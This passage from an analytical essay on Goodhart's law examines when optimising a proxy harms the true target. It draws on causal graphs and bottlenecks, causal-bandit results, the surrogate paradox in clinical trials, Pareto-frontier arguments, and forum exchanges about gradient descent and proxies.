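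With hidden causes, this can fail even though X is still a bottleneck for Z. In one of their examples, a hidden coin toss U affects both Z and Y. Z takes the opposite value to U, X copies Z, and Y is 1 when X and U differ and 0 otherwise. Without interference, X and U always differ, so Y is always 1. Forcing X to either 0 or 1 makes it differ from U only half the time, so the average of Y falls to 0.5.

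Suppose two types of patient need different drugs, and nurses can tell the patients apart although the records do not show the difference. Ordering the same drug for everyone would help only half of the patients. The deletion test is still correct here, because once the drug is fixed, the nurses' judgement has no further effect. But fixing the drug also destroys the match between drug and patient that was producing the good results. This suggests some caution about imposing a uniform value of a proxy, such as the same nail quota for every factory, even when the proxy is a bottleneck.

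In another example, the hidden cause affects X and Y instead. With one set of equations, setting Z gives an average payoff of almost 1, while setting X gives about 0.5. With other equations on the same graph, setting X gives 2 and setting Z gives 1.5. The graph doesn't determine which variable is better to set, so people have to experiment.

What the graph can do is rule out the sets that are never best. Lee and Bareinboim prove that the following procedure does so exactly:

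1. Start a group containing only the target.
2. Add every variable upstream of the target that shares a hidden cause with a member of the group.
3. Add everything that the new members affect on the way to the target.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the group stops growing. The direct causes of its members that lie outside the group form its border.

A set of variables is a candidate, meaning that it can be the best one to set for at least some equations, if and only if it equals the border this procedure finds after we cut all the arrows into the set. In the coin-toss example, with no arrows cut, the group grows from Y to Z and then to X. It now covers the whole graph, so the border is empty and doing nothing is a candidate. If we cut the arrow into X, Z is no longer upstream of Y, so the group stays at Y and the border is X. X is therefore the only other candidate, and there is no need to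 try setting Z. The set of the target's direct causes is always a candidate, whether or not there are hidden causes.

Lee and Bareinboim also simulated the chain with a hidden cause of X and Y. The best action was to set Z to 0 and leave X alone. A strategy that always set both variables never found it, because setting both has the same effect as setting X alone. After 1,000 rounds, that strategy had earned an average of 272 fewer units of reward than always choosing the best action would have. A strategy that used the same learning algorithm but chose only among the candidates fell short by 16 units.

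The 2018 results assume that people can set every observed variable except the target. *Structural Causal Bandits with Non-Manipulable Variables* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2019) drops this assumption. Its example, like Etievant and Viallon's, is obesity, which people can act on only indirectly, for instance by drinking less soda. In the nail factory, people can also act only indirectly on the direct causes of value.

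The graph also settles less when there are several outcomes and no agreed way to weigh them. *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu, 2026) identifies which sets of variables could lead to a Pareto optimum, a state where no listed outcome can be improved without worsening another. It corrects a 2025 test that accepted sets that could never lead to one. The corrected test still yields only a list of candidates, and choosing among them requires a view about trade-offs.

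Elahi and his co-authors also discard any action that a random mixture of other actions would match or beat on every outcome. This makes sense if the outcomes are what people ultimately want, but it can go wrong if they are members of a separating set. A factory that alternated each month between the 10-gram and 1-gram moulds would average 550,000 nails and a mould size of 5.5 grams. Both averages are better than the 5-gram mould's figures, but the factory would earn about 5,923 roubles a month instead of 10,000.

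### How a bottleneck gets lost

Calling a proxy a bottleneck means claiming that certain arrows do not exist. Machine count has only one path to value because whoever drew the factory's graph included no arrow from machines to the size or strength of the nails. If the real factory has such an arrow and the graph omits it, an ordinary mid-chain proxy will pass the deletion test. Incomplete graphs therefore tend to show too many bottlenecks.

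Some variables can be left out of the network harmlessly, such as working hours, which would only split the arrow from machine count to number into two without adding a new path. But suppose more machines in the same shed leave less room for nails to cool, and badly cooled nails are brittle. Machine count then also affects value through strength, so number is no longer a bottleneck between machine count and value.

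A graph can also be right at first and become wrong later, which Mateusz treats as a distinct cause of Goodhart failures. This would happen if a ministry used to pay separately for new machines but then told the factory to buy them out of its steel budget.

Sometimes what looks like one proxy is two variables. Suppose some machines make roofing nails and others make tacks, which are worth much less. The manager can raise the total count by replacing roofing-nail machines with tack machines. In a more detailed graph, roofing nails and tacks each have their own arrow to value, and the total count is only their sum, so deleting it leaves both routes open.

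Extending the graph in time can also add routes. Suppose the manager can run the machines overnight, which makes more nails this year but wears the machines out. This year's nail count is a bottleneck for running hours if the target is this year's value, but not if the target also includes next year's value, because running hours also affect next year's nails through wear. The two years' counts together would form a separating set, but the second count is known too late to guide this year's decision.

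*Non-Stationary Structural Causal Bandits* (Kwon, Choe and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem when people choose interventions one period at a time. In its worked example, each of two periods has variables X and Z and a reward Y. If each period is analysed alone, the only candidates are doing nothing and setting Z. A graph that joins both periods shows that the variable to set for the second period's reward is the first period's X. Someone who analyses the periods separately would not set X in the first period, and by the second they no longer can.

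Hidden common causes affect which variables are worth setting, but not the deletion test, which only follows arrows forward from the actions. *Partial Structure Discovery is Sufficient for No-regret Learning in Causal Bandits* (2024) proves that leaving certain hidden causes out of the graph makes people miss at least one candidate set, while leaving out others does not change the candidate sets.

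Observational data usually fit more than one graph, so Park and Lee give an algorithm that looks for sets that could be best in at least one graph that fits. That standard is sensible for deciding what to try, but anyone relying on a proxy to be safe needs a stricter one. They should treat the proxy as a bottleneck only if it passes the deletion test in every graph consistent with the evidence.

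## Why a bottleneck can still mislead

Wentworth writes in *Constructing Goodhart* that optimising a proxy "would work just fine" if the graph is complete and the proxy lies on every path from the action to the target. This is true in the linear factory model, where an extra machine changes value by *ad*, the number of nails it makes (*a*) times the value of each nail (*d*). If *a* and *d* are both positive, adding a machine increases value.

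That model uses the same *a* and *d* in every case. In practice, an action may raise the proxy in some cases and lower it in others, and the proxy may affect the target more in some cases than in others. If these variations are related, the average effect on the target can have the opposite sign to *ad*.

Medical statisticians have studied this problem closely. Researchers running a drug trial often can't wait for the outcome that matters to patients, so they measure a surrogate, the medical term for a proxy, such as tumour shrinkage in place of survival. The statistician Steffen Lauritzen proposed a strict standard, under which a strong surrogate is a bottleneck that carries the treatment's entire effect on the outcome.

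Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, showed that even a strong surrogate can mislead about a treatment's effect. A treatment can improve the surrogate on average, and raising the surrogate can improve the outcome on average, while the treatment makes the outcome worse on average. They called this the surrogate paradox and found that it can occur without a second path from the treatment to the outcome. Some later papers use a looser definition, which requires only that better surrogate values go with better outcomes. The factory's smaller mould can be an example under that definition, though it does its damage along a second path.

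### A reversal with only one path

As an invented example, suppose a company changes its shift rota, and the change affects how alert the workers are only through how long they sleep. Sleep in hours is the proxy P, and a score for alertness is the target T. The workers fall into two groups:

| Group | Effect of the rota on P | Effect of one more unit of P on T | Effect of the rota on T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
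| 60% of workers | +1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 40% of workers | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Average | +0.2 | +0.46 | −0.34 |

More sleep is good for everybody, and the rota gives workers an average of 0.2 hours more. Average alertness still falls by 0.34, because the workers who lose an hour need it far more than those who gain one.

Multiplying the two averages gives a predicted gain of 0.092. But the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, and here the covariance between the rota's effect on sleep and the value of sleep is −0.432. Both averages are exact, so measuring them more precisely would not correct the prediction.

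The same calculation applies to a single decision under uncertainty. If a manager has one worker and thinks there is a 60% chance that the worker belongs to the larger group, the rota raises expected sleep and lowers expected alertness. Wentworth's claim holds for each worker separately, because anyone who sleeps longer becomes more alert, but the company goes wrong by optimising average sleep.

Chen and colleagues built their own example around drugs for irregular heartbeat, and Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, reproduce its numbers. The probabilities are hypothetical. If we take the surrogate to be a regular heartbeat and the outcome to be survival, there are two types of patient that the researchers cannot tell apart:

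- For 30% of patients, a regular heartbeat is vital: 98% survive with one and none without. The drug lowers the share of them who have one from 98% to 79%.
- For the other 70%, it makes almost no difference: 99% survive with a regular heartbeat and 98% without. The drug raises the share who have one from 2% to 99%.

Overall, the drug increases the share of patients with a regular heartbeat by 62 percentage points, and a regular heartbeat increases survival by 30 points. But the drug reduces survival by about 5 points. Among 1,000 patients, it saves about 7 of the 700 and kills about 56 of the 300.

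### Conditions that exclude a reversal

A surrogate that cannot produce the paradox is called a consistent surrogate. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele (2013) studied conditions that make a surrogate consistent. To state them, let *u* stand for everything that affects both the proxy and the target, such as which group a worker belongs to. Assume that the people running the trial assign the action A at random, with A = 1 for the treatment and A = 0 for no treatment. For a bottleneck, two conditions are enough:

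```
Pr(P > p | do(A = 1), u) ≥ Pr(P > p | do(A = 0), u)   for every p and u
E[T | do(P = p), u] never falls as p rises            for every u
```

The first line means that in every group, the proxy is at least as likely to exceed any given level with the action as without it. The second means that in every group, raising the proxy never lowers the average target. Together they guarantee that the action does not lower the average target in any group. Since the action doesn't change the sizes of the groups, it cannot lower the overall average either.

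If the action also has a direct effect, the line about the target needs to cover that as well:

```
E[T | do(A = a, P = p), u] never falls as p rises,
                           or as a goes from 0 to 1   for every u
```

So the action must not harm the target in any group when the proxy stays fixed. A proxy can therefore be safe without being a bottleneck. If a new mould made more nails and also made each one stronger, the planners could judge it by the nail count without risk of harm, though they would underestimate its benefit.

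The rota breaks the condition on the proxy because it reduces sleep in the smaller group. The heart drug breaks it too for the 30% of patients who depend on a regular heartbeat. In both examples the target never falls as the proxy rises.

The condition on the proxy also concerns its whole distribution, not just its average. Suppose the workshop that sells sets of one hinge and one handle has 5,000 handles a month and cannot store surplus hinges. Its usual supplier delivers 5,000 hinges a month. A new supplier delivers 2,000 half of the time and 10,000 the other half. Switching to the new supplier raises the average delivery to 6,000 hinges but lowers average sales from 5,000 to 3,500 sets. In this example, nothing affects both deliveries and sales except through the number of hinges, and an extra hinge never reduces sales. Average sales fall because the new supplier makes small deliveries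 more likely.

For a similar reason, Ju and Geng (2010), in *Criteria for surrogate end points based on causal distributions*, used criteria based on distributions instead of averages. They showed that a surrogate can pass a test based on averages and still indicate the wrong direction of change in the distribution of outcomes.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If the smaller group made up 5% of the workers instead of 40%, the rota would still reduce that group's sleep, but average alertness would rise by 0.045. In this example, the rota raises average sleep but lowers average alertness when the smaller group makes up between about 9% and 50% of the workers.

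### Three sources of reversal

VanderWeele also traced the paradox to three possible sources, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* presents as questions to ask about any surrogate:

- Might the treatment harm the outcome directly, without going through the surrogate?
- Might the surrogate and the outcome go together because of confounding, meaning that something else affects both?
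- Might the treatment affect the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it?

The last possibility is a failure of transitivity. If A raises P and P raises T for the same person over the range in question, then A raises T for that person. But if both effects are only averages over different people, A may not raise T on average.

In the rota example there is no direct effect, and transitivity fails. Whether confounding also contributes depends on how it is defined. Which group a worker belongs to affects both sleep and alertness, so the graph contains a common cause. But suppose that under the old rota both groups slept equally long and the amount of sleep varied at random. The company could then estimate the correct average effect of sleep on alertness, 0.46, from records of that time or from an experiment that set people's sleep at random. It would still make the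 wrong prediction, because the common cause links who gains sleep to who needs it.

Consistent with this, Ju and Geng attribute the paradox to unobserved confounders. Yin and colleagues call the unmeasured confounder, together with the missing outcome data, the fundamental reason for it. They consider only variables with two values. In that setting, the product rule holds exactly for a strong surrogate with no hidden common cause: the treatment's effect on the outcome is its effect on the surrogate times the surrogate's effect on the outcome. Researchers can therefore predict the size of the effect on the outcome as well as its sign. The rule does not hold in the hinge example because a delivery can take more than two values.

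If the company recorded each worker's group, it could look at the groups separately and see the problem before changing the rota.

### When more stops being better

A bottleneck can also fail when the proxy has a best level and the optimiser goes past it. Suppose a town uses 100,000 nails a year, worth 5 kopecks each, and every surplus nail costs 1 kopeck to store. The factory can change only its machine count, so the number of nails is a bottleneck. At 100,000 nails, the output is worth 5,000 roubles. At 300,000 it is worth 3,000 roubles, and at 600,000 it is worth nothing.

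If the factory has never made more than 90,000 nails, planners can't find this peak in its records. They have to either go past it or know how many nails the town needs. But once they know the peak, the bottleneck is very useful, because they can order 100,000 nails and leave the factory to decide how to make them.

The best level may also differ from person to person. In *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017) count how many people an action harms instead of averaging its effects. Suppose a treatment worsens the surrogate for at most a share *c*₁ of people, and raising the surrogate from any level to any higher one worsens the outcome for at most a share *c*₂. Ma and colleagues call it an individual surrogate paradox when the treatment worsens the outcome for a share larger than *c*₁ + *c*₂, the most one might expect.

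This cannot happen with a strong surrogate that has only two values, because the treatment can change a person's outcome only by changing the surrogate. Anyone it harms either had their surrogate lowered, which puts them in the first share, or was harmed by a rise, which puts them in the second. The rota also stays within the limit, since it reduces sleep for 40% of workers, more sleep harms nobody, and 40% end up less alert. So a paradox can appear in the average without appearing in the number of people harmed.

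The limit can fail when the surrogate has three levels. Suppose half of all people do well only at the low level and the other half only at the medium level. Raising everybody from low to medium, medium to high, or low to high would in each case harm half of them. But a treatment that moves the first half from low to medium and the second half from medium to high harms everyone, even though it never lowers anyone's surrogate.

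The limit can also fail with two levels if the surrogate is not a bottleneck. In one example that Ma and colleagues constructed, the treatment lowers nobody's surrogate and a higher surrogate harms nobody. The treatment improves the average outcome by 0.03 but harms 23.5% of people.

### One total, several ways to change it

So far, setting the proxy to a given value has meant one definite thing. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, examine what happens when it doesn't. In their hypothetical example, researchers conclude that high cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend diets that lower it. They don't know that there are two kinds of cholesterol, and that LDL causes heart disease while HDL prevents it. Total cholesterol depends on both:

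| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

Bringing everyone's total to medium could therefore lead to a risk of 0.1 or 0.8, depending on how it was done. Spirtes and Scheines assume that 20% of people have high HDL and, independently, 40% have high LDL, which makes the overall risk about 0.48. A drug that brings the total to medium could thus cut heart disease by almost four-fifths or raise it by about two-thirds. Existing records would show a risk of about 0.61 at the medium level, because most people there have high LDL, and this matches neither outcome.

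A randomised trial would not settle the matter, because each trial tests one way of changing the total, and its results would not show that another way might have the opposite effect. Spirtes and Scheines think the most informative honest answer is the whole range of possible effects, here 0.1 or 0.8, but they also accept "can't tell" as an answer.

The ambiguity disappears if heart disease depends only on the total. In another version of the example, the risk is 0.1 at a low total, 0.3 at a medium one and 0.8 at a high one, whatever the mixture. Any method of setting the total to medium then gives a risk of 0.3. The effect on a different disease that depends on HDL alone would still be ambiguous. Changing a proxy can therefore have a clear effect on one target but an ambiguous effect on another.

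Total cholesterol therefore has the same problem as the combined count of roofing nails and tacks. It passes the deletion test only if the graph leaves out HDL and LDL, which each affect heart disease through their own path.

### Several surrogates at once

When a treatment affects an outcome along several paths, one response is to measure a surrogate on each. Luo, Cai and Geng (2019), in *Criteria for Multiple Surrogates*, point out that earlier criteria for avoiding the paradox relied on one surrogate that blocks a single path from treatment to outcome, but many treatments work along several. They derive criteria for a group of surrogates, using stochastic orders of random vectors.

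A random vector here is a list of surrogates whose values vary together. In the usual stochastic order, one list ranks above another if every quantity that never falls when any surrogate rises has at least as high an average under the first list. If a treatment moves the surrogates up in this order, and the outcome never falls when any surrogate rises, the average outcome cannot fall.

Checking each surrogate separately is not enough. Suppose the workshop makes 5,000 hinges and 5,000 handles in half of all months, and 1,000 of each in the other half. It sells them in sets of one hinge and one handle, so it sells 3,000 sets a month on average. After a reorganisation, it makes 6,000 hinges and 2,000 handles in half of the months and the reverse in the others. Average output of both parts has risen by 1,000, but the workshop now sells only 2,000 sets a month because the good months for hinges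 no longer coincide with the good months for handles. The reorganisation does not count as an improvement in the vector order, because the chance of making more than 4,000 of both parts has dropped from a half to zero.

Luo and colleagues also give conditions under which the treatment's effects on the surrogates and on the outcome must have the same sign. These conditions apply when the treatment and the outcome are independent given the values of all the surrogates.

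An order of this kind cannot rank the nail factory's moulds, because none of them beats another on both number and size.

### When the claim holds, and what data can check

Optimising a bottleneck cannot lower the average target if the proxy has one clear meaning, the action moves the proxy upwards in every group, and a higher proxy never lowers the target in any group. The claim that the proxy is a bottleneck can be relaxed to the claim that the action has no harmful direct effect. Data can only partly check these conditions:

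| Condition | What data can show | What they cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The action has no harmful direct effect in any group | How the action affects the target in an experiment that holds the proxy fixed | Harm in a group that nobody has recorded |
| The action makes higher proxy values at least as likely in every group | How the distribution of the proxy moves in a randomised trial, overall and in recorded groups | A fall in a hidden group |
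| Raising the proxy never lowers the target in any group | The effect in experiments that set the proxy, over the levels they reach | What happens at untried levels or in hidden groups |
| Each value of the proxy has the same effect however people reach it | Whether different methods of reaching it give different results | Whether an untested method would match |

Hidden groups are the main difficulty. Ma and colleagues note that even a randomised trial doesn't usually show what share of people a treatment harms, because nobody in it receives both the treatment and the alternative.

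*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions, from earlier work by Parast and others, that do not involve hidden groups. Higher surrogate values must go with better outcomes in both arms of a trial, the treatment must make higher surrogate values at least as likely as they are without it, and treated people must do at least as well as untreated people with the same surrogate value. Researchers can check all three in a trial that measures both the surrogate and the outcome.

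The heart-drug example fails the check that compares treated and untreated patients at equal surrogate values. Among patients without a regular heartbeat, about 97% of the untreated survive but only about 10% of the treated. The check therefore detects the reversal, but the gap looks like direct harm from the drug, although the drug does no direct harm in this example. The gap arises because most treated patients who still have an irregular heartbeat belong to the type that cannot survive one, whereas hardly any untreated patients with an irregular heartbeat do.

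A trial that can run this check has already measured the outcome, so it doesn't need a surrogate to find out whether the treatment works. The harder case is a new trial that records only the surrogate. Yin and colleagues give a test for that case. It combines the surrogate results from the new trial with outcomes for untreated people from an earlier study, and requires an outside estimate of how much the surrogate affects the outcome. For a strong surrogate and variables that are either 0 or 1, the paradox is impossible if that effect is larger than either of these two numbers:

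```
Pr(P = 0 | treated) + Pr(P = 1 and T = 1 | untreated)
2 × Pr(P = 1 and T = 1 | untreated) + Pr(P = 0 and T = 0 | untreated)
```

So the surrogate's effect on the outcome must be large enough, not just positive. In the heart-drug example, the two numbers are about 0.37 and 0.62, and the surrogate's effect is 0.30, so the test correctly does not rule out a reversal. When the effect is too small to pass, the paradox could have produced exactly the same data, so no analysis of those data can exclude it without further assumptions.

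*Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) proposes a way to estimate the risk instead of giving a yes or no. Researchers use an earlier study that measured both variables to estimate how the outcome depended on the surrogate in each arm. They then generate many altered versions of these two curves and apply each pair to the surrogate values in the new study. The share of versions in which the treatment harms the outcome is called the resilience probability, so a high value means a high risk, despite the name. If even slight changes to the curves often produce harm, the surrogate is a poor guide.

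*A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) develops this approach for evidence from several studies, using weaker assumptions about how closely the new relationship matches the old one. Researchers still have to decide which alternative curves are plausible, and they cannot determine this from the surrogate values in the new study.

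## Why the harm depends on earlier optimisation

Optimising a proxy that is not a bottleneck doesn't always damage the other paths. If a factory's mould is so big that its nails are useless, a smaller mould lets it make more and better nails. *Constructing Goodhart* therefore adds a second argument, about the system's state before anyone starts optimising the proxy.

### From a random start

In a causal graph with randomly chosen parameters, Wentworth expects that raising a proxy close to the target will cause no Goodhart effect, at least at first, because a change that raises the proxy is as likely to help the parallel nodes as to harm them.

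Individual changes can still do harm. If there are ten parallel nodes and each independently has an even chance of being worse off, the chance that a change harms none of them is 1 in 1,024. But the gains and losses tend to offset each other. Suppose a change from a random starting point adds 1 to the target through the proxy, and each parallel node independently adds a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The target then falls in about 16% of cases with one parallel node and 37% with nine, but the average gain is 1 in both.

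*All I know is Goodhart* makes a similar point about an agent that doesn't know what its proxy leaves out. If every possible omission is exactly as likely as its opposite, the two cancel in the agent's expectations, so it will maximise the proxy.

The symmetry can fail even in a system that nobody has tuned, because scarcity alone can create a trade-off. If a factory always uses up its 1,000 kilograms of iron, and heavier nails are always worth at least a little more, then a smaller mould always produces more nails but makes each one lighter and less valuable, even if the factory chose its current mould at random.

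Random choice may also be a poor model of how people pick a proxy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains the law geometrically for programs that learn by trial and reward. On the paper's LessWrong page, a commenter who had not yet read it argued that this explanation makes Goodhart failures the general case only if reward functions are chosen at random. Two random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so moving along one makes almost no progress along the other. The commenter called the random choice "an extremely dubious assumption". Wentworth doesn't need random graphs to be realistic, because he uses them only as a contrast to real systems.

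### From a Pareto optimum

Real systems have usually had some optimisation already. Wentworth expects most of them to start from a Pareto optimum, where nobody can improve one quantity without worsening another. He doesn't think they start from the best possible point, where any change would do harm with or without a proxy.

His reason is that a factory treats number, size and strength as performance indicators. If a change obviously improves one of them and has no downside, everyone soon agrees to make it. Trade-offs are more contentious. The sales department and quality assurance argue about number and size, then settle on a compromise that is probably not the best one.

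At a Pareto optimum, raising one quantity must worsen at least one other, but not necessarily all of them. Wentworth's claim that optimising a proxy from there will definitely harm "all the other objectives" is therefore too strong unless there are only two quantities. For example, if small nails cool faster and come out stronger, a smaller mould increases number and strength and reduces only size. The factory could still have started from a Pareto optimum.

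The weaker statement is enough for Wentworth's purposes, since damage along one path can outweigh the gains on all the others. But the harm depends heavily on which quantity gets worse. If only the nails' shine gets worse, the factory can make many more nails before anybody loses much.

Wentworth allows that optimisation can help at first. If a factory's culture of unnecessary perfectionism has left it making far too few nails, pressure to make more will help until the factory passes the best compromise between quantity and quality.

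### The disc example

An example from the comments on *Constructing Goodhart* shows that the starting point matters. The target is *x* + *y*, the proxy is *x*, and the possible values form a disc where *x*² + *y*² can't exceed 2. Suppose the optimiser raises *x* while holding *y* fixed until it reaches the edge of the disc, then follows the edge until *x* is at its maximum.

| Start (*x*, *y*) | Total at the start | Highest total on the way | Total at the end |
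| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| (0.5, 1.32) | 1.82 | 2 | 1.41 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |
| (1.2, 0.75) | 1.95 | 1.95 | 1.41 |

The first two starts are inside the disc. The other three are on the Pareto frontier, the part of the edge where *x* and *y* trade off. From (0, 0) the total only rises. From (0.5, 1.32) it rises to 2 and then falls, and from the last two starts it only falls.

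Every route ends at the same point, so pushing *x* to its limit does net harm exactly when the starting total is above 1.41. If the start is equally likely to be anywhere in the disc, this is true about 9% of the time. On the frontier, it is true of every start except the two endpoints. The optimiser's mistake is always to ignore *y*, and whether this does net harm depends on how far earlier optimisation had already raised the total.

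The loss is worse if the target is the product *xy*, another case from the comments. Pushing *x* from (1, 1) to its limit then reduces the target from 1 to 0.

Miguel, the commenter who proposed the example, originally allowed only points on the circle itself. Someone objected in a reply that *x* would then have no obvious appeal as a proxy, since it is the interior points that make it look good. The correlations support this. *x* has a correlation of 0.71 with the total over the whole disc, but only 0.20 over points spread evenly along the frontier.

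Wentworth's argument seems to leave unexplained why anyone would have noticed that the proxy predicts the target if real systems sit on the frontier. One answer is that the frontier moves. If the limit changes from month to month, as iron deliveries do, and the factory keeps *x* equal to *y*, then *x* predicts the total perfectly. The records show what happens when the whole frontier moves outwards, whereas someone who pushes the proxy moves along it.

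### When the first step does harm

With two quantities, there is a simple condition for whether the target falls straight away. Let K₁ be the proxy and K₂ the parallel node, and let w₁ and w₂ be the amounts by which one more unit of each raises the target. If the frontier is smooth, small steps along it satisfy

```
λ1 dK1 + λ2 dK2 = 0
```

where λ₁ and λ₂ are positive. The ratio λ₁/λ₂ is an exchange rate: the amount of K₂ that people give up for one more unit of K₁. Substituting dK₂ = −(λ₁/λ₂) dK₁ into the change in the target gives

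```
dT = w1 dK1 + w2 dK2
   = (w1 − w2·λ1/λ2) dK1
```

Raising the proxy therefore does immediate harm when λ₁/λ₂ is greater than w₁/w₂.

On a frontier that bulges outwards, like the disc's, λ₁ and λ₂ are also the weights that make the current point the best choice. The condition then means that the existing compromise already gives the proxy too much weight relative to the parallel node. On a frontier that curves inwards, like the one for the number and weight of nails, no weights make an intermediate point the best choice, but the exchange rate still gives the right answer.

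In the disc, w₁ and w₂ are both 1 and the exchange rate is *x*/*y*. At (0.5, 1.32) the rate is 0.38, so the total initially rises by 0.62 per unit of *x*. At (1.2, 0.75) the rate is 1.6, so the total falls by 0.6 per unit of *x*.

At (1, 1) the two effects cancel, so a small increase in *x* barely changes the total. Raising *x* by 10% lowers the total by only 0.6%, but raising it by 41%, to its limit, lowers the total by 29%. A factory that had found the best compromise could try a slightly higher nail quota, see no measurable loss and wrongly conclude that higher quotas were safe.

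The Pareto argument does not determine which side of the best compromise a system starts on. Wentworth's two departments could have settled on too many nails or too few. The argument therefore implies that something other than the proxy will get worse, but not that the target will fall immediately.

The system's history may help planners judge whether further optimisation will do harm. If they start counting nails because the factory has been making too few, the first gains are probably real. If they have rewarded the count for years, the factory has probably already passed the best point. Planners can also estimate the exchange rate by watching what the factory gives up to make extra nails. How that trade would affect the target is harder to find out, and people often use a proxy because they don't know this.

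### Pareto optimal with respect to what?

The commenter who offered overfitting as a simpler example of Goodhart's law also assumed that optimisation starts near a Pareto optimum. Someone replied, "pareto optimal with respect to what?" The term makes sense only when there are several objectives, and the overfitting example hadn't listed any. The same person added that in the causal account, the objectives are internal nodes of the graph, such as the number, size and strength of the nails.

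The commenter answered that the competing objectives were error on the training data and error on new data, and that people can see only the first before they deploy a model. These objectives could compete in a model that already performs well, which was the case the commenter had in mind. But a network with random parameters does badly on both kinds of data, so early training usually improves both, much as *x* can be raised from (0, 0) without a trade-off.

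The choice of nodes affects how much the premise implies. Every mould in the earlier nail calculation is Pareto optimal if the nodes are the number and weight of nails, but only the 5-gram mould is if the sole node is the total value of the output. Adding more quantities generally makes more states Pareto optimal, until almost anything a factory does qualifies. Raising the proxy then nearly always makes something worse, but we can infer very little about the target from that.

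Wentworth's reason for expecting a Pareto optimum applies only to quantities that somebody tracks. Suppose the factory tracks number and size but not strength, and has reached a Pareto optimum for those two. Making more nails must then make them smaller, but their strength could rise or fall, as it could from a random start. There may be a way to make the nails stronger without changing their number or size, but nobody has a reason to look for it.

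Earlier optimisation may also have weakened the nails. If the factory once switched to cheaper, weaker steel and spent the savings on more of it, it made more nails of the same size, and anyone reading the figures saw no drawback. Optimisation can therefore do some of the damage to an untracked quantity before anyone settles on a single proxy.

If the factory had tracked only the count, a Pareto optimum would be the highest possible count, and nobody could raise it further. So the argument assumes that people first looked after several quantities and somebody then began to push one of them. This fits a factory where the foremen used to look at the nails and the planners see only a number. It fits less well when people build a system from the beginning to maximise a single measure.

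### The exchange about simulations

Wentworth developed the causal model in response to Garrabrant's question, *How does gradient descent interact with Goodhart*. Gradient descent improves a score through many small steps, each in the direction that improves it fastest. Garrabrant asked whether a high proxy score reached this way is worth less than the same score found by drawing options at random. He worried, for example, that a program designing rockets to win human approval might find designs that people approve of but that don't fly.

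Evan Hubinger and Peter Schmidt-Nielsen tested this with small neural networks. They trained one network on random data to serve as the target, and a second on 50 points from the first to serve as the proxy. They then drew a million random points and moved each 50 steps in the direction that raised the proxy. The optimised points did fairly consistently worse on the target than original points with the same proxy score. The result reversed when they trained the proxy to match the target's slopes instead of its values.

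Neither result shows net harm, because the experiment compared points that had equal proxy scores and did not compare each point with its starting position. An optimised point could be worse than a random point with the same score and still be better than its starting position.

John Maxwell argued in the same thread that optimising the proxy should usually help. The proxy's slope is the target's slope plus the slope of an error. If the error's slope is uncorrelated with the target's, the proxy's slope still correlates positively with the target's, so the best results from gradient descent should be better on average. He added that the error may change in size, since machine learning models tend to be less accurate on inputs unlike their training data.

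According to Wentworth, earlier optimisation undermines the assumption that the slopes are uncorrelated. Raising *x* does not affect *y* inside the disc, but it always lowers *y* on the frontier.

Wentworth's answer was the causal graph. A reply, apparently by David Manheim, agreed that random functions are the wrong setting but was unenthusiastic about random graphs. (Another comment in the thread describing such simulations links to code under Manheim's name.) The replier had simulated proxies picked at random from the middle of a causal graph, and others picked for their high correlation, and found neither particularly useful. He thought people have some grasp of causal structure and don't choose metrics at random for high correlation, but make mistakes in their causal reasoning or miss ways somebody could interfere with the metric.

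Wentworth responded that a graph with random parameters starts nowhere near a Pareto frontier, so one would have to push the system to the frontier before optimising the proxy to see Goodhart effects. This might explain why the simulations were unhelpful, but they are weak evidence for it, because the reply gives no figures and does not claim that the harm was absent, and its writer notes that he was looking for something more specific.

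The two explanations are compatible. A mistake in causal reasoning can explain why someone ignores a parallel node, and earlier optimisation can explain why ignoring it causes harm. The finding by Majka and colleagues about ignored causal structure supports the first explanation but is not evidence for or against the second.

### Do people take every free improvement?

Wentworth offers no data for the claim that real systems have used up their free improvements. His reason, given in the thread, is that people do fine at optimising whatever node they are in charge of, and that the difficult part is the trade-offs between distant nodes. The claim is most plausible for changes that are obvious, cheap and within one person's control.

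But good local decisions can leave the whole system short of the frontier. Suppose the sales department can speed up the production line, which raises its own score by 1 and lowers quality assurance's by 2. Quality assurance can add inspections, which raise its own score by 1 and lower sales' by 2. Each department optimises its own node by acting, whatever the other does. But when both act, both scores fall by 1, so undoing both changes would improve both scores.

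A push for more nails could then do some good at first, if it led the departments to make that deal. It could also lead people to look harder for improvements nobody had noticed. In either case, the proxy and the parallel nodes might improve together for a while.

Unused improvements of this kind delay the trade-off but don't remove it. In the disc, if an optimiser starts at (0.5, 1), the goal rises by 0.5 before the optimiser reaches the edge, then falls by 0.59 if it keeps going. The proxy *x* rises throughout, so tracking it doesn't show when to stop. For reinforcement learning, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* proposes an early-stopping rule that provably avoids the fall.

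## Proofs about proxies that leave something out

Wentworth's argument is informal, so it doesn't show how bad the harm can get or exactly which assumptions produce it. Economists and computer scientists have proved results about similar situations. An early result concerns workers who divide their effort between several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure.

### Paying for one task out of two

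*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output. One of its examples is the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics expect teachers paid this way to put more effort into teaching the basic skills that the tests cover and less into encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

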